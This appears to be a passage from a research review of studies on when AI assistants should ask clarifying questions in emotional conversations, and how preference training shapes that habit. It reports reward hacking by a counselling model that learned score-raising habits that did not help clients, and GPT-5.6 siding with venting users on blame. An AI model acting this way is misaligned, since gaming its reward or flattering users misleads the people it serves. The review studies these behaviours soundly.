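By 2026 researchers had begun to report the opposite problem. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) compared human therapists with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2, and found that the models drastically over-used probing. "Over-used" here means more than the human therapists did, since Baldo and colleagues aimed to describe the difference, not to judge which approach is better.

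They used transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy and related treatments, some from real sessions and some from training demonstrations. They gave each model the transcript up to a certain point and had it write the therapist's next turn, as Shaikh and colleagues did in 2023. They also had models play both therapist and patient, which produced 40 sessions with no human therapist to imitate. A separate model labelled every turn using ten "moves", such as inquiry, interpretation and planning an action, and one turn could contain several.

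Inquiry was the models' most common move. Baldo and colleagues defined it as seeking information or a deeper understanding of what the client means. They used a separate category for questions that test a client's fixed belief, so not every question counted as inquiry. Licensed psychologists agreed with each other fairly well about which turns contained an inquiry, and the model that classified the turns agreed with them at least as well.

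Either the newer models or the more detailed prompt could explain the change, and the two studies can't separate these explanations. Baldo and colleagues gave each model a detailed prompt that they had developed with clinicians. GPT-3.5 also had instructions to play a therapist in 2023, but it still asked less than crowd workers, so such instructions alone may not explain the change.

The human comparison had also changed. Crowd workers in a support chat have to find out about a stranger's problem, while a therapist in the middle of treatment may already know the client well. The format may also exaggerate the reversal. Turns in a therapy session are often short, and some of the therapist's are only a "yeah" or "I see", while a model writes a full paragraph with room for a reflection and a question. If researchers count the share of turns that contain an inquiry, the model's longer turns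 are more likely to qualify.

Baldo and colleagues found that the models' mix of moves changed markedly depending on whether they continued a human therapist's session or led their own. A model that imitates the human turns before it may seem more human when continuing a session than it would with a user. Shaikh and colleagues tested models only inside human conversations, so their figures may understate how differently GPT-3.5 behaved from humans on its own.

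Results from motivational interviewing are more mixed. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) scored models with methods developed for human therapists, including the ratio of reflections to questions. Of four performance measures, this ratio was the hardest for models, and earlier research had also found that models used questions to keep a conversation going. But three of the models produced 2.8 to 8.7 reflections per question, well above the two that trainers consider good. Overall, the leading models did as well as an addiction psychiatrist who had unlimited time to write each reply.

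These results are compatible with those of Baldo and colleagues. Suppose an assistant tells the bereaved user that three weeks is very recent, that they seem to miss their brother as well as their mother, and that they sound worn out, and then asks what happened between them. That reply has an excellent ratio of reflections to questions, three to one. But if every reply ends with a question, the user never gets to talk without having to answer one.

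As *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* points out, the ratio gives credit for an elaborate reflection but not for a simple "yeah", even though "yeah" is sometimes the most natural and helpful response. A model can therefore score well by saying more than a good listener would.

### Assistants in everyday use

The reversal may not hold in ordinary use. Baldo and colleagues studied models that had been given clinical instructions, and most users don't give any.

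*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT models and Bing Chat. The conversations were mostly about everyday tasks and not specifically emotional. The assistants asked clarifying questions in 2% of their turns, and in 45% they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

The paper's headline finding is that the models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. The humans in that comparison are the users, who clarified in 6% of their turns. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also used a separate set of conversations in which crowd workers played an assistant. Those workers clarified in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models. They differed more clearly from the models in how much they said, giving more than the user needed in only 5% of turns. The two sets of conversations involved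 somewhat different tasks, but they give little reason to think a person in the assistant's position would have clarified more often.

Counting questions doesn't show whether they were needed, so Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also built RIFTS, a benchmark meant to test this with 1,740 opening messages from real chats. They trained a model to predict what the user would do next. If the user would probably have to correct or clarify something, the assistant should ask a clarifying question first. If the user would probably build on the answer, it should ask a follow-up question. Otherwise, it should just answer. One message that called for a clarifying question came from someone asking what to do about a friend who wouldn't help them.

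The tested models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, chose correctly 23% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. They scored badly because they almost never asked clarifying questions. They were right for 96% of the messages that needed no question and 2% of those that needed one.

This is strong evidence that the assistants of 2024 asked too few clarifying questions, though the labels are rough. The prediction model was only modestly better than chance at forecasting what users would do. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only messages for which its forecast was correct and confident. A user's later correction also doesn't prove that a question at the start would have prevented it, or that the user would have preferred to be asked.

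Evidence on newer assistants in emotional conversations is more anecdotal. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, in Chinese and English. GPT-5 was among the best at identifying emotions but ranked last for emotional dialogue in Chinese and second to last in English.

In one case, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then suggested ways to communicate with him and offered a list of solutions to choose from. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, asked whether she had felt something stuck in her chest as she forced a smile through the meal. This question reflected her feelings back to her more than it sought information.

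Lv and colleagues describe this "solution-output mode" as a habit of models that are good at recognising emotions. Their examples suggest that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, still leaned towards giving advice. The examples don't show how often this happened or whether later models do the same.

An assistant may also need fewer questions if it gets better at guessing what the user wants. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-5.6's first replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts, half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. They left out posts that contained words such as "vent" or "advice", so the model had to rely on subtler cues. Its replies to the venting posts were moderately more soothing, by 0.58 of a standard deviation.

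GPT-5.6 evidently responded to some difference between the two kinds of post. But it also agreed more with the venting writers' accounts of what had happened and who was to blame, so the adjustment wasn't purely an improvement. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether the model held back advice from people who were venting, did not count questions, and had no human replies for comparison.

In at least one careful test, models with clinical instructions asked questions more often than human supporters did. The firm evidence that ordinary assistants ask less often than human supporters comes from outdated models, and these newer studies don't establish whether that gap has narrowed, closed or reversed.

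### Counting questions about the kind of help

Most of these studies would have missed it if a model had asked what kind of help the person wanted. Scholich and colleagues counted requests for elaboration. In their interviews, the closest thing to such a question came from one therapist, who preferred to set out some options and ask the client what they thought of them. *HEART* gives credit for helping someone clarify what they need, but under the same heading as asking a follow-up question or suggesting a concrete next step.

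Baldo and colleagues' categories come closest to capturing questions about whether someone wants advice or listening. Such a question could count as "goal setting", which means working out what a client wants to work towards, or as "process alignment", which means checking whether the pace and approach suit the client. Psychologists labelled transcripts of both human and model-led sessions, and recorded 1,472 instances of inquiry, 60 of goal setting and 9 of process alignment. Their agreement on which turns counted as process alignment was also poor. There were too few examples of goal setting and process alignment to compare people with models reliably.

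The numbers may be small partly because of the setting. A therapy client has usually settled the purpose of treatment before the transcribed session begins, while the bereaved user has settled nothing with the assistant. Opening messages to general assistants are therefore better for studying clarifying questions.

Researchers could start with the posts that Chi and colleagues collected. Each writer had chosen a forum for venting or for advice, which roughly indicates what they wanted. Researchers could sort the first replies by whether the model or person asked which kind of help the writer wanted, guessed correctly or guessed wrongly. Counting the wrong guesses would give an estimate of under-asking, and counting the questions that the post had already clearly answered would give an estimate of over-asking.

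## Why preference training favours answering at once

Ordinary assistants from 2024 almost never asked a clarifying question, even when the user would probably have to correct the answer. Preference training is one likely cause, because raters usually judge a single reply, while a question mostly helps by improving the next one. Experiments partly support this explanation, but they also suggest that models asked too few follow-up questions before preference training. In 2026, the same kind of training pushed a counselling model towards asking too many.

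### Why a complete guess looks better than a question

Suppose a rater compares the list of steps for the bereaved user with the question about what kind of help the user wants. The rater can judge directly whether the steps are kind and sensible. To judge the question, the rater has to imagine the user's answer and the assistant's next reply. The list looks more helpful, so the rater picks it.

The scoring model learns from such choices. In one common method, the assistant writes a batch of replies to the same message, and training makes those that score above the batch's average more likely and the others less likely. Because training compares each score with that average, it keeps making questions rarer if they score even slightly below advice.

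An invented example shows when this goes wrong. Many people send an assistant the same message. Half want it to listen, 30% want solutions and 20% want information. Scores run from 0 to 10, and c stands for the effort, delay or irritation that a clarifying question causes the user.

| What the user wants | Share of users | Advice at once | Question, rated alone | Question, then fitting help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
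| Listening | 50% | 3 | 4 | 9 − c |
| Solutions | 30% | 9 | 4 | 9 − c |
| Information | 20% | 5 | 4 | 9 − c |
| Average | | 5.2 | 4 | 9 − c |

When raters judge single replies, advice scores 5.2 and a clarifying question scores 4. When they judge the whole conversation, they also see the help that follows the user's answer. Asking then scores 9 − c, where c is the question's burden on the user, so it beats advice whenever c is below 3.8. Single-turn ratings would train the assistant to give advice even if the question were almost no burden.

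Asking is much harder to justify when most users want the same thing. If 90% want solutions and 5% want each of the other two, immediate advice averages 8.5, and asking does better only when c is below 0.5. Most people who send a message such as "What should I say to my brother?" probably want solutions, and a rater who prefers the direct answer is usually right.

The threshold of 3.8 overstates the case for asking, because it compares asking with giving advice, which is a poor guess when half the users want listening. Suppose a listening reply scores 9 with people who want it and 4 with everyone else. It averages 6.5, so asking does better only if the question lowers the score by less than 2.5. Some users will also say "I don't know" or choose something that doesn't help. If one user in five does so, and the next reply scores 4 with them, asking averages 8 − c and the threshold drops to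 1.5. An assistant therefore has less reason to ask when it guesses well or when its users can't say what they need.

### Raters who don't know what the user wanted

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that training would ideally maximise the value of the whole conversation to real users, given what each of them wanted. In practice, it maximises the value of one reply as judged by raters, who have to guess what the user wanted. Raters may guess wrong, or they may like things that users don't, such as long answers.

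In the invented example, a rater who doesn't know which kind of user sent the message goes by the average scores and chooses advice every time. If the users did the rating themselves, those who wanted listening would choose the question, which they score 4 against 3 for advice. The vote would then be a tie, so letting users judge would remove some of the bias even if they saw only one reply. If they judged the whole conversation, and asking the question lowered the score by one point, everyone except those who wanted solutions, or 70% of users, would choose the question.

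Herlihy and colleagues present both causes as conjectures, and their tests don't establish either one. They used a language model to classify 600 messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chat assistants, and it labelled more than 23% as missing something critical. One was from a person who didn't know why their friend barely talked to them any more. GPT-4 answered most of these messages directly.

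Herlihy and colleagues then simulated users who wanted a film that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them. When the request left out most of the requirements, asking up to three questions first led to recommendations that met more of them. But the simulated users never lost patience, and the researchers used a reply's length to measure its burden on the user, so asking a question counted as the least burdensome option. That is reasonable for films, but a grieving person might find a fifteen-word question harder to deal with than a page of suggestions.

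### Training experiments with emotional support chats

Shaikh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they trained a model themselves and tested it on the same crowd-worker support chats as GPT-3.5. They first gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They then gave it preference training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate scoring model. They saved ten versions at each stage and checked how closely the timing of each version's questions matched that of human supporters' questions.

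Supervised training had no clear effect on this agreement, but it fell as preference training went on. The correlation was −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifying questions, where −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline.

These correlations describe where the model asked questions, not how often. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of turns after supervised training to 16.0% after preference training, while clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. There were at most about 1,100 supporter turns, so the model asked roughly ten clarifying questions or fewer, and the figure of −0.78 depends on very few messages. The ten versions were also stages of one training run, which makes them weaker evidence than ten separately trained models would be.

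The preferences in this experiment came from UltraFeedback, which uses AI judgements in place of human ones. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also tested versions of Llama 7B, another small model, that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Some were trained with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which relies on a scoring model. Agreement in the table again runs from 0 (chance) to 1.

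| Llama 7B version | Follow-up questions (share of turns) | Agreement with humans | Clarifying questions (share of turns) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before either kind of training | 15.6% | 0.18 | 3.0% | 0.14 |
| After supervised training | 15.2% | 0.19 | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| After supervised training and DPO | 11.2% | 0.12 | 2.1% | 0.05 |
| After supervised training and PPO | 12.1% | 0.13 | 2.6% | 0.07 |

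Both methods cut follow-up questions by between a fifth and roughly a quarter, so the effect doesn't depend on AI-generated preferences. But the model's rate was only 15.6% before either kind of training, compared with 27.9% for the human supporters. That initial difference makes up about three quarters of the gap after training.

The pattern was different for clarifying questions, which the untrained model asked about as often as people did. Their frequency fell most during supervised training, and PPO partly reversed the drop. Shaikh and colleagues give no margins of error for the Llama models, and changes of less than one percentage point could easily be noise. There is stronger evidence that preference training made the placement of both kinds of question less like people's.

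The support chats in these experiments took place between crowd workers, so they may differ from conversations that people start on their own. None of the experiments isolated questions about the kind of help a person wants, and the models were small and now old. The results show that preference training can reduce follow-up questions in such chats, but it is unknown whether it still does so in current assistants, which developers train with more varied methods.

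### Questions in preference data

If raters undervalue questions, the replies they reject should contain more questions than the ones they prefer. In UltraFeedback, Shaikh and colleagues found at least one question in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones, a difference far too large to be chance in a data set of that size. However, they counted every question, including ones like "Shall I make this shorter?" that don't try to find out what someone meant. They also report 18.4% as the share for the whole data set, which can't be right if the other two figures are, so the exact gap is uncertain.

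Human raters also tend to prefer direct advice to clarifying questions. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset of human choices between paired replies. Its method finds differences between the replies without a preset list, and a language model then describes each difference in words. One difference was whether a reply gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions. Replies that did so won 7 percentage points more often, after adjusting for length.

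The preference against questions is mild, since in an otherwise even pair the response with the question would still win about 46 or 47 times out of 100. The data covers many topics, and a correlation can't show that the question itself put raters off. But HH-RLHF was one of the three sources of human preferences behind the Llama models, so this preference may have contributed to the decline in those models.

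A scoring model can also strongly favour one reply when human raters are divided. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of replies on which raters disagreed. In about a fifth of the disagreements they examined, the original request had left something open. Scoring models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. An assistant trained with such a model might learn to respond the same way to everyone who sent the bereaved user's message, even if only half of them wanted listening.

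AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, had a clearer bias. Zhang and colleagues asked an AI judge to score replies to requests that left something open. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while replies that answered several possible readings at once averaged 8.48. In a separate benchmark, they found six cases in which a model had asked for clarification, and the AI judge marked that model as the loser in five.

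In an emotional conversation, the higher-scoring kind of reply could combine sympathy for the bereaved user, steps for approaching the brother and facts about grief. A rater would find something in it for every kind of user. But a user who wanted to be listened to would have to read past the steps and facts, and might take the length as a sign that nobody was listening. Neither test used emotional conversations, so the scores don't show how a judge would rate such a message.

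### A counselling model that learned to ask too much

Preference training doesn't always discourage questions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model using a scoring model trained on the choices of clinical psychologists. The counselling model learned habits that earned a high score without helping the client. Its score from the scoring model rose throughout training, but an AI judge's ratings of its simulated counselling sessions, on a scale of 1 to 6, reached 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 near the end.

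Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found those habits by having another language model inspect high-scoring replies during a second training run. It listed 20 habits. One was asking two or more separate questions in a single turn. Another was offering alternatives, such as "either we can do this, or if you'd rather, we could do that", and leaving the client to choose. By the end of the original run, more than 90% of the trained model's replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four.

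Offering someone a choice of topics is very close to asking what kind of help they want. In one example, a client had just said that prayer was all they could do about their stress. The model acknowledged this, then asked whether they wanted to talk about anything else or stay on the same subject. Offering that choice adds little when the client has already said what is on their mind.

Psychologists know from practice where a good question can lead, so they may give it credit even when they see only one reply. That would explain why the result differs from the general preference data, but Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues did not compare psychologists with other raters. It is also possible that the psychologists liked well-chosen questions, while the scoring model learned only to favour questions in general. Similarly, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about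 60%, though it is very unlikely that any psychologist wanted this.

The finding about multiple questions is weaker than it looks because the instructions to the inspecting model listed them as a typical fault. The instructions did not mention menus. Many of the 20 habits have nothing to do with questions, so the 90% figure doesn't measure over-questioning.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues repeated the training with conversations of up to four replies and a simulated client, and the model again learned to ask several questions at once and to offer options. But the scoring model still rated each reply given only what had come before it, and the total was an average of those ratings, so a question got no direct credit for the answer it drew out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against rating a reply together with the turn that follows, which researchers have proposed as a remedy.

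Correcting the habit might also suppress useful questions. In the second run, each menu lowered a reply's score by the same amount, whether it was the first in the conversation or the tenth. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues accept that a habit can be harmless in one reply and a problem only when it spreads. A developer who penalised every menu might stop the model from pestering clients, but also from asking the bereaved user a single useful question.

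Models can ask too many questions outside counselling too. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whole dialogues and deducts points for extra turns, much like c in the invented example. In general question answering, K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user meant but asked so many questions that its overall score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score. The users in these tests wanted facts, so the results are weak evidence of how many turns suit someone who is grieving.

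### Other reasons why assistants answer at once

Models may have seen too few questions in the examples they imitate. Shaikh and colleagues used UltraChat conversations for supervised training, and only 11.8% of the samples contained a question from the assistant. More training on UltraChat did not worsen the Mistral model's agreement with humans, which counts against this explanation. But the first saved version had already completed a tenth of the training, so the study could have missed an early change. Llama also asked fewer clarifying questions after supervised training, so the explanation remains possible.

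The tendency may start even earlier. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues point to research in which models followed instructions without being trained to, probably because the text they first learn from contains many instructional articles. That would fit the low rate of follow-up questions in the untrained Llama model. If so, neutral preference training would not be enough, and developers would have to actively train models to ask questions.

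System prompts are another possible cause. These instructions, which a developer places before a conversation and users usually can't see, could tell an assistant to answer without asking. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues could not see Bing Chat's system prompts, so they could not rule this out for its logs. Instructions can greatly change how often a model asks questions. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate, its share of follow-up questions nearly quadrupled to 42.3%, well above the human rate.

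But models also answer at once without a system prompt that discourages questions. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly answered incomplete requests directly with its default system message. In the Mistral experiment, the training changed but the instructions stayed the same, so the instructions can't explain the decline in agreement. These studies didn't test how much system prompts matter in consumer products.

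Finally, raters may prefer an immediate answer because users do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed ratings that 1,396 users gave in 2023 to replies to their own messages. Among replies to the same message, longer ones tended to score higher, by 5.6 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of length. In written feedback, Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%.

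This complicates the suggestion that raters like long answers more than users do. A reply that only asks a question is short, so even the person who wrote the message would probably rate it lower. But Chen and colleagues did not measure questions, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, where people may want a full discussion. The participants also rated the first replies before seeing how each would affect the rest of the conversation, so their ratings, like other single-turn ratings, don't account for those effects.

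People do not always prefer practical answers. Movva and colleagues found that on Reddit, replies offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance were preferred 10 percentage points more often. In another data set, Community Alignment, raters favoured concrete steps over abstract advice about mindset by 17 points. Neither comparison involved a question, but they suggest that the preference for practical answers depends on who is rating and what they want.

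Developers of consumer assistants can also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. Herlihy and colleagues treat such ratings as a possible measure of a conversation's value, but did not test whether questions get worse ratings. No published study appears to have tested this in emotional conversations. Like a hired rater, a user who rates a question as soon as it appears judges it before seeing the help it could lead to. Even a rating at the end would need checking against how the person feels, since people in the experiment on written support rated a comforting message as highly as the one that relieved more of their distress.

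## How users react to advice and to being questioned

Preference training teaches an assistant what raters choose, but most raters never had the problem described in the message. Other researchers have measured how replies affect the people who receive them. Their results differ on whether practical suggestions are comforting. The most detailed experiment on asking questions before answering involved choices such as which earbuds to buy. Evidence on how distressed people experience questions comes mostly from comments in small studies.

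### Practical suggestions and feeling heard

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each person then got a written reply from either Bing Chat or another participant, who had been instructed to make them feel understood. The replies were similar in length. Yin and colleagues told some recipients the true source and others the wrong one, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of believing a machine wrote them. The averages below come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page that reanalyses the published data. In total, 456 people evaluated the reply they received.

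| Average rating | Bing Chat's replies | Human replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| How heard the recipient felt (out of 7) | 5.74 | 5.17 |
| Emotional support, as judged by outsiders | 5.76 | 4.64 |
| Practical support, as judged by outsiders | 3.28 | 4.31 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that Bing Chat did better partly because it avoided excessive practical suggestions, which they say may be less effective at making people feel heard. Their data give this idea little support. Across all the replies, the correlation between practical support and feeling heard was −0.02, effectively zero. Bing Chat's replies had fewer suggestions and higher scores for feeling heard, which alone should have pushed the correlation below zero. Since it stayed near zero, people who got more suggestions from the same kind of writer evidently felt no less heard. Emotional support correlated with feeling heard, but it explained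 only about 3% of the variation.

This weakens one argument for asking first. In their CNA article, Walker and Lopez-Perez cite the 2024 experiment to support their warning about excessive suggestions. The experiment doesn't establish that warning, though it may still be right, because a simple correlation could miss a harm that starts only at the fifth or sixth suggestion.

Scores for feeling heard were 0.68 points lower among people who believed a machine had written their reply, while Bing Chat's wording raised scores by 0.57 points. Wakslak describes the two effects as essentially cancelling each other out in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*. Users of a chat assistant know they are talking to a machine, so the higher scores for Bing Chat's wording don't show that an assistant would comfort them better than a person would.

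Bing Chat also made people feel heard, and none of the ten replies reproduced on the course page contains a question. In a typical reply, it told someone who had lost their job that it must have been a huge shock and that they had every right to feel worried. An assistant can therefore show that it has understood a person's feelings before it knows what kind of help they want.

### Specific suggestions as comfort

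Walker, Lopez-Perez and their colleagues reached a different conclusion about suggestions. They ran five studies with 1,233 participants in total, according to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). They compared messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from people. The messages were about everyday situations, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house.

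In one experiment, 390 participants imagined a situation involving anger, fear or sadness and read a reply without knowing whether a model or a person had written it. They rated the models' replies as more emotionally supportive than the human ones for anger and fear, but the ratings did not reliably differ for sadness. In the fear scenario, the models' replies made people calmer than the human replies did, but did not reduce their fear more.

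To find the reason, the team added or removed an acknowledgement of the person's feelings, such as "I totally understand why you feel sad", but this made no difference to how helpful the messages were. Two further experiments pointed to "actionable support", the team's term for specific and realistic suggestions. Participants found messages with such suggestions more comforting, and the messages improved some of their emotions, whether a person or a model had written them. When the human messages offered comparable help, participants judged them just as supportive as the models' messages.

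*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, a preprint of this research, reports a test of acknowledgement with 196 participants and a test of actionable support with 188. It concludes that the models' advantage seems limited to offering tactics that people can use. This is narrower than claiming that advice comforts people better than listening does. All the messages were attempts to comfort someone, so the experiments compared better and worse ways of comforting.

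Suggestions probably also seem more helpful for imagined problems than for real ones. Someone imagining an untidy house hasn't already tried talking to their housemates, whereas a bereaved user may already have tried whatever the assistant suggests.

### How far the two findings conflict

The two teams credit nearly opposite features of the models' replies. Yin and colleagues point to emotional support and restraint with suggestions, while the Manchester and Durham team found that specific suggestions explained the advantage and acknowledging feelings didn't. This may be partly because the teams studied different models. Bing Chat had instructions to reply empathetically and offered less practical support than people did, while the later models tended to go further than people by spelling out steps.

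The teams also measured different things. Yin and colleagues mainly asked whether people felt heard, while the other team asked how supportive the messages were and how they changed people's emotions. A reply can do well on one measure and not the other, as in Batenburg and Das's experiment. But the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Bing Chat's replies also left people slightly more hopeful and less distressed than the human ones did.

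"Actionable" also differs slightly from "practical". Actionable support included next steps, but also breathing techniques and step-by-step ways to see a situation differently. An assistant with no view on the brother could still suggest a way for the bereaved user to get through a sleepless night. That suggestion is less likely to be wrong than advice about a quarrel the assistant knows little about.

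The direct conflict is therefore small, because Yin and colleagues didn't show that suggestions make people feel less heard, and the other team didn't show that more suggestions are always better. Developers can't learn from either result how many suggestions are too many. Walker and Lopez-Perez advise offering one manageable step rather than a list of remedies, which is consistent with both sets of results but goes beyond them.

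If a specific suggestion can comfort people who didn't ask for advice, then guessing what a user needs is less risky than it seems, and a question must demand less of the user to be worth asking. This applies best to anger and fear. For sadness, the models had no advantage over people, so there is less reason to assume that suggestions help, though they still might. This fits the idea that support should match the need.

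### Accepting flawed answers after being asked

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an assistant asks clarifying questions before it answers. The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or planning a trip to New York. Half got an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions, each offering two options with a short description of each option's benefit and drawback.

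Each decision came with three firm requirements, which stayed on screen next to the answer. Zheng and colleagues prepared all the answers in advance, and each participant saw one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. In one of the six decisions, participants needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it. A flawed answer would fit their choice but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

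| Result | Answer at once | Two questions first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers after which people asked for something they preferred | 19% | 11% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
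| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, and left them with fewer preferences to explain afterwards. Some of the increase in acceptance was justified, because more people accepted correct answers. Spending less time on review isn't necessarily a problem either, since people can check an answer faster when it fits their needs.

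The clarifying questions mostly made participants more willing to accept whatever answer followed, and did not make them better at telling correct answers from flawed ones. Participants accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than flawed ones without the questions, and 24 points more often with them.

The effect appeared mainly in the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of answers whose flaw lay in one of those topics, compared with 43% when it lay elsewhere, which is close to the rate for people who had answered no questions. They were also less likely to point out the flaw when they had answered a question on that topic (23% versus 37%). Someone who has just said they want to install the lock themselves may feel that installation is settled and not check the delivery date.

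Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this came from being asked or from getting a more personal answer, because people who had answered the questions got paragraphs that matched their choices on those topics, while the others got one of the two options at random. General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people may have felt that this task was under control without trusting the assistant more in general.

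### What would carry over to someone in distress

The same thing could happen when a distressed user wants help with a decision. Suppose the bereaved user mentions that the brother has to agree the funeral bill by Friday. The assistant asks whether they would rather write or phone, and the user chooses to write. The assistant then drafts a gentle letter to post, which would arrive on Monday. Like the smart lock that the customer could install themselves, the letter fits the user's choice but would arrive too late. A user who feels that the assistant has understood them may not notice.

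In one respect, the danger could be greater for the bereaved user, who has no list of requirements to check the letter against. Zheng's participants had the requirements in front of them and still accepted about half of the flawed answers after answering questions. Some of the facts relevant to the letter, such as the argument at the hospital, may not have come up at all, so neither the user nor the assistant can check the letter against them.

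It is less clear how a real personal stake would change people's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues point out that their participants didn't have to live with the results of their decisions. Someone who might become estranged from a brother over a badly worded letter has more reason to read it carefully than someone choosing earbuds in a hypothetical scenario. But they may be so exhausted, or so relieved to have any letter, that they send it without reading it carefully.

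The finding has little bearing on a user who chooses listening, because that user has no plan to accept too quickly and came largely to feel understood. An assistant can still get something important wrong, for example by describing the brother's silence as a punishment. If answering a question makes people less inclined to correct such a remark, the user could come to believe it. This is a guess, because Zheng and colleagues tested only errors that broke a stated requirement.

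The gain in satisfaction also calls for caution, because it was less than half a point on a seven-point scale and people were rating the assistant rather than how they felt. A grieving person could be more satisfied with the assistant after it asked a question without feeling any less sad.

The low effort that participants reported is also hard to generalize to emotional conversations. Only 17% agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, and the average rating was 2.8 out of 7. But Zheng and colleagues generated 54 candidate questions and kept the 18 that two researchers thought most likely to reveal a preference that mattered. Each offered two clear options on a practical matter. "Advice or listening?" also offers two options, but the person may feel they have to justify needing either.

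### Effort, irritation and dropping out

The closest evidence on people under strain comes from *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), a feasibility study of a chatbot that helps people see a stressful situation differently. Users disagreed about its questions. Some wanted more, especially if their problem was complicated. One wanted more time to get acquainted so the chatbot could tailor its replies, and another found it hard to fit everything important into a short message.

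Others found the exchange tiring. One said it lasted "much longer than I cared for", and another said a basic source of stress didn't need so many turns. This complaint was most common among people with milder stress, who felt a long conversation was out of proportion to their problem. These are individual comments, so they show that both reactions occur but not how common each is.

The complaints also concern a series of questions. Asking a bereaved user what kind of help they want takes a single turn, and a complaint about the eighth follow-up question is poor evidence against doing that. Zheng's experiment used two questions, so it can't show the effect of asking one either. The first question does have a drawback of its own, because it comes before the person has received any help. An assistant can reduce this drawback by acknowledging the loss in the same reply.

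People sometimes quit when questioning runs long. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), a chatbot interviewed 30 people about possible symptoms of dementia. Eleven interviews ended early, but that total greatly overstates how many people gave up on the questions, because the chatbot itself ended seven after wrongly concluding that the person wanted to finish. Patients stopped two others because of the time involved, after more than an hour each.

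Only 19 of the 30 participants filled in the questionnaire. They were mostly positive, but people who had a bad experience may be missing. One said that the follow-up questions helped to get a better understanding of their problems. Others complained of repeated questions, or of two or three questions combined into one. Answering three questions at once takes more effort than their length suggests, because the user has to remember them all, decide which matters most and perhaps apologise for skipping the rest.

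None of these studies measured whether people felt interrogated. One person in the dementia interviews liked not having the pressure of answering questions with a human present, which suggests that a machine's questions may feel less like an interrogation than a person's. But that person had agreed to a medical interview and expected questions, unlike a user who opens a chat to talk about their mother.

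How much a question burdens the user also depends on its quality. Zheng and colleagues cite research on web search in which good clarifying questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them. They also cite a study in which clarifying questions increased people's trust and confidence but demanded more mental effort. A vague question can leave the user to work out what the assistant needs to know. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), which tested chatbots as interviewers, one participant found the opening question too broad and spent several turns getting the chatbot to make it more specific.

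"Can you tell me more about how you're feeling?" would fit almost any message, and the user can't tell what the assistant will do with the answer. "Has your brother been in touch at all since the funeral?" is easier to answer and shows that the assistant has read the message. It is also more useful if the assistant is about to suggest a way to contact him. But if the user only wants to talk about their mother, it turns the conversation to a problem they hadn't chosen to discuss.

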